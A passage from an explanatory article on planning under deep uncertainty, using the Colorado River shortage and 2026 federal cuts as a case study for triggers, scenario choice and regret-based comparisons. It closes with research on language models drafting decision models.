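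The river's flow has since stayed low. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) gives an average natural flow of 12.4 million acre-feet a year for 2000–2024, compared with 14.6 million since 1906. Both of the study's warning conditions have therefore been met, because 25 years can't average 12.4 million unless some eight-year period averages less than 13 million. The drought had begun a decade before the study, though, so the analysts had recognised a danger that was already developing. In August 2026, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, together held less water than at any time since May 1957, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026). By October, Lake Mead was at 27% of capacity and Lake Powell at 22%, Duhownik reports in *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*.

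The Bureau of Reclamation concedes in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) that two decades of action had "not been sufficiently robust" to stop the decline. The states spent years negotiating new rules but couldn't agree on who should take less water. KJZZ reports in *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) that the downstream states offered new cuts, while the upstream states argued that poor snowfall was already reducing their supply.

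The federal government imposed its own plan on 21 August 2026. The plan reduces the downstream states' use from 7.5 million to 6.25 million acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028, according to National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*. It requires no cuts upstream. Nevada sued three days later, and Arizona asked to join the case in October. The government's response is due by 10 December, according to Cowboy State Daily's *AG* (2026).

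Water deliveries are also in dispute. The Arizona Daily Star's *CAP joins lawsuit against US over Colorado River cuts* reports that the head of Arizona's main canal system claims the upstream states have, for the first time, delivered less than the required 82.5 million acre-feet over ten years. Upstream officials blame the climate and deny breaking the agreement. The study used a lower threshold of 75 million acre-feet over ten years, so the claim doesn't establish that deliveries have missed the study's upstream goal.

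The check identified conditions that would endanger Lake Mead, and those conditions persisted. But finding them didn't settle who should give up water, which the states had to agree on. We also can't tell from this case whether the study improved the river's management, because there is no similar river managed without such a study to compare it with.

### Plans with trigger points

The portfolios in the Colorado study were adaptive. Each year, the simulated managers checked the levels of the two reservoirs and the previous five years of flow. If these measurements fell below set thresholds, the managers introduced the next remedy on the list. Analysts call the measurements signposts and the thresholds triggers. A planner can also draw several sequences of actions as branching paths and mark the conditions for moving from one to another. One such method is Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways,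 which RAND lists as related to robust decision making.

A trigger has to allow for the time a remedy takes. Suppose the council will buy more buses if its charge fills the existing ones, and new buses take 18 months to arrive. If the number of passengers grows by 200 a month, the council must order the buses while there are still 3,600 free seats. If it grows by 400 a month, the council must order them when 7,200 remain. The checker needs an upper limit on how fast passenger numbers could grow, but doesn't have to predict when the buses will fill up.

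Bloom compared different triggers for action on the Colorado River. Managers who acted on milder warnings missed their goals in fewer futures, but the possible costs covered a wider range. No trigger was best in every future, because managers sometimes invested too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

Learning which future is unfolding can also take a long time. In one of Bloom's examples, a planner in 2012 gives a 50% chance to declining flows, 25% to severely declining flows and 25% to everything else. The river then stays near its historical average until 2020 and declines severely afterwards. By 2040 the planner has ruled out the milder futures but still isn't certain that the decline is severe, so waiting for certainty before acting would have taken more than 28 years.

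The people involved must also carry out the agreed action once conditions reach the trigger. A checker who examines only the thresholds would miss the risk that they won't. The new federal plan for the Colorado River lets officials revise the rules every two years as conditions change, but the first set was challenged in court within days.

### What the list of futures leaves out

Critics object that the results depend on which futures the analysts include. In its 2026 draft plan, the Bureau of Reclamation tested each option against 400 possible sequences of river flow. It chose some of them from a set of 5,600, after removing 996 that it considered dubious because they were so wet. It also chose half of the 400 partly because they differed from the sequences it already had. This is a sensible way to look for different kinds of failure, but it makes the percentages hard to interpret. About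 half of the sequences are drier than the average since 1988, which doesn't mean such a future has a 50% chance of happening. The Bureau describes the method as non-probabilistic and says that scientists don't agree on how likely the different flows are.

Practitioners can reply that the choice of futures affects the percentage of failures more than it affects the conditions for failure. Suppose the council drops 250 of its 1,000 runs, all of them successes with plenty of free bus seats. The share of failures rises from 32% to 43%, but the box with few seats and many refunds still has the same density and coverage. An error in the traffic model is more serious, because it could move the edges of the box.

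Surprises are harder to deal with. Lempert and colleagues hope that a large enough set of futures will include one close to whatever happens, and they tested their safety-valve policy against some deliberately surprising ones. But analysts have to describe a surprise before a computer can test a policy against it, and nobody in 1930 could have described the danger of CFCs.

This 2022 article notes that the severity and length of the Colorado drought were unexpected, and planners who relied on a single forecast would have been no better prepared. Triggers also give some protection, since managers can respond to low water in Lake Mead without having foreseen its cause.

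Another objection is that comparing plans by their largest regret can favour overly cautious ones, because it gives an unlikely future as much weight as a likely one. If the buses have a 60% chance of having room, plan A's expected score is 68 and plan B's is 61, but plan B's largest regret is still smaller. This is only because of the future with full buses and many refunds. Without that future, plan A's largest regret falls to 20 and plan B's stays at 30.

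Proposing a plan that the council would never adopt can change which plan it chooses. Suppose someone proposes a plan D that scores 115 in the first future and 0 in the others. Plan B's regret in the first future rises to 45, while plan A's largest regret is still 40, so the council would switch from B to A. Practitioners can answer that they can show the council where each plan does badly and let it weigh the risks, as in the question about the buses, instead of picking the plan with the smallest maximum regret.

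There is little evidence that the method leads to better results. The Bureau tried it in a pilot study, adopted it for the 2012 study and used it again in 2026. An alliance of large American water utilities also recommends methods of this type. This shows that experienced planners find such methods useful, but not that their plans turn out better. Researchers could test this by giving some planning teams the method and others a single best forecast, then comparing how their plans perform, though for water supply this might take decades.

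### Using AI to write the models

Researchers have begun to study whether AI could do some of the preparation. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) explores using models such as GPT-4 to draft decision models that compare climate policy options against several conflicting goals. It treats the drafts as a starting point for people to discuss and revise, but suggests that they might be usable with little revision when time is very short. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) uses generative AI to build models together with the people a plan affects.

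Computers can already produce millions of futures by varying the figures on a list, so a language model would be more valuable for suggesting what to add to the list. It might point out that drivers could register their cars as taxis, or that employers could move their offices, before the council has thought of either. People would still have to decide how to represent these possibilities and whether to believe the scores. And if the consultant used the same language model to design the scheme, it might leave the same possibility out of both the scheme and the test.
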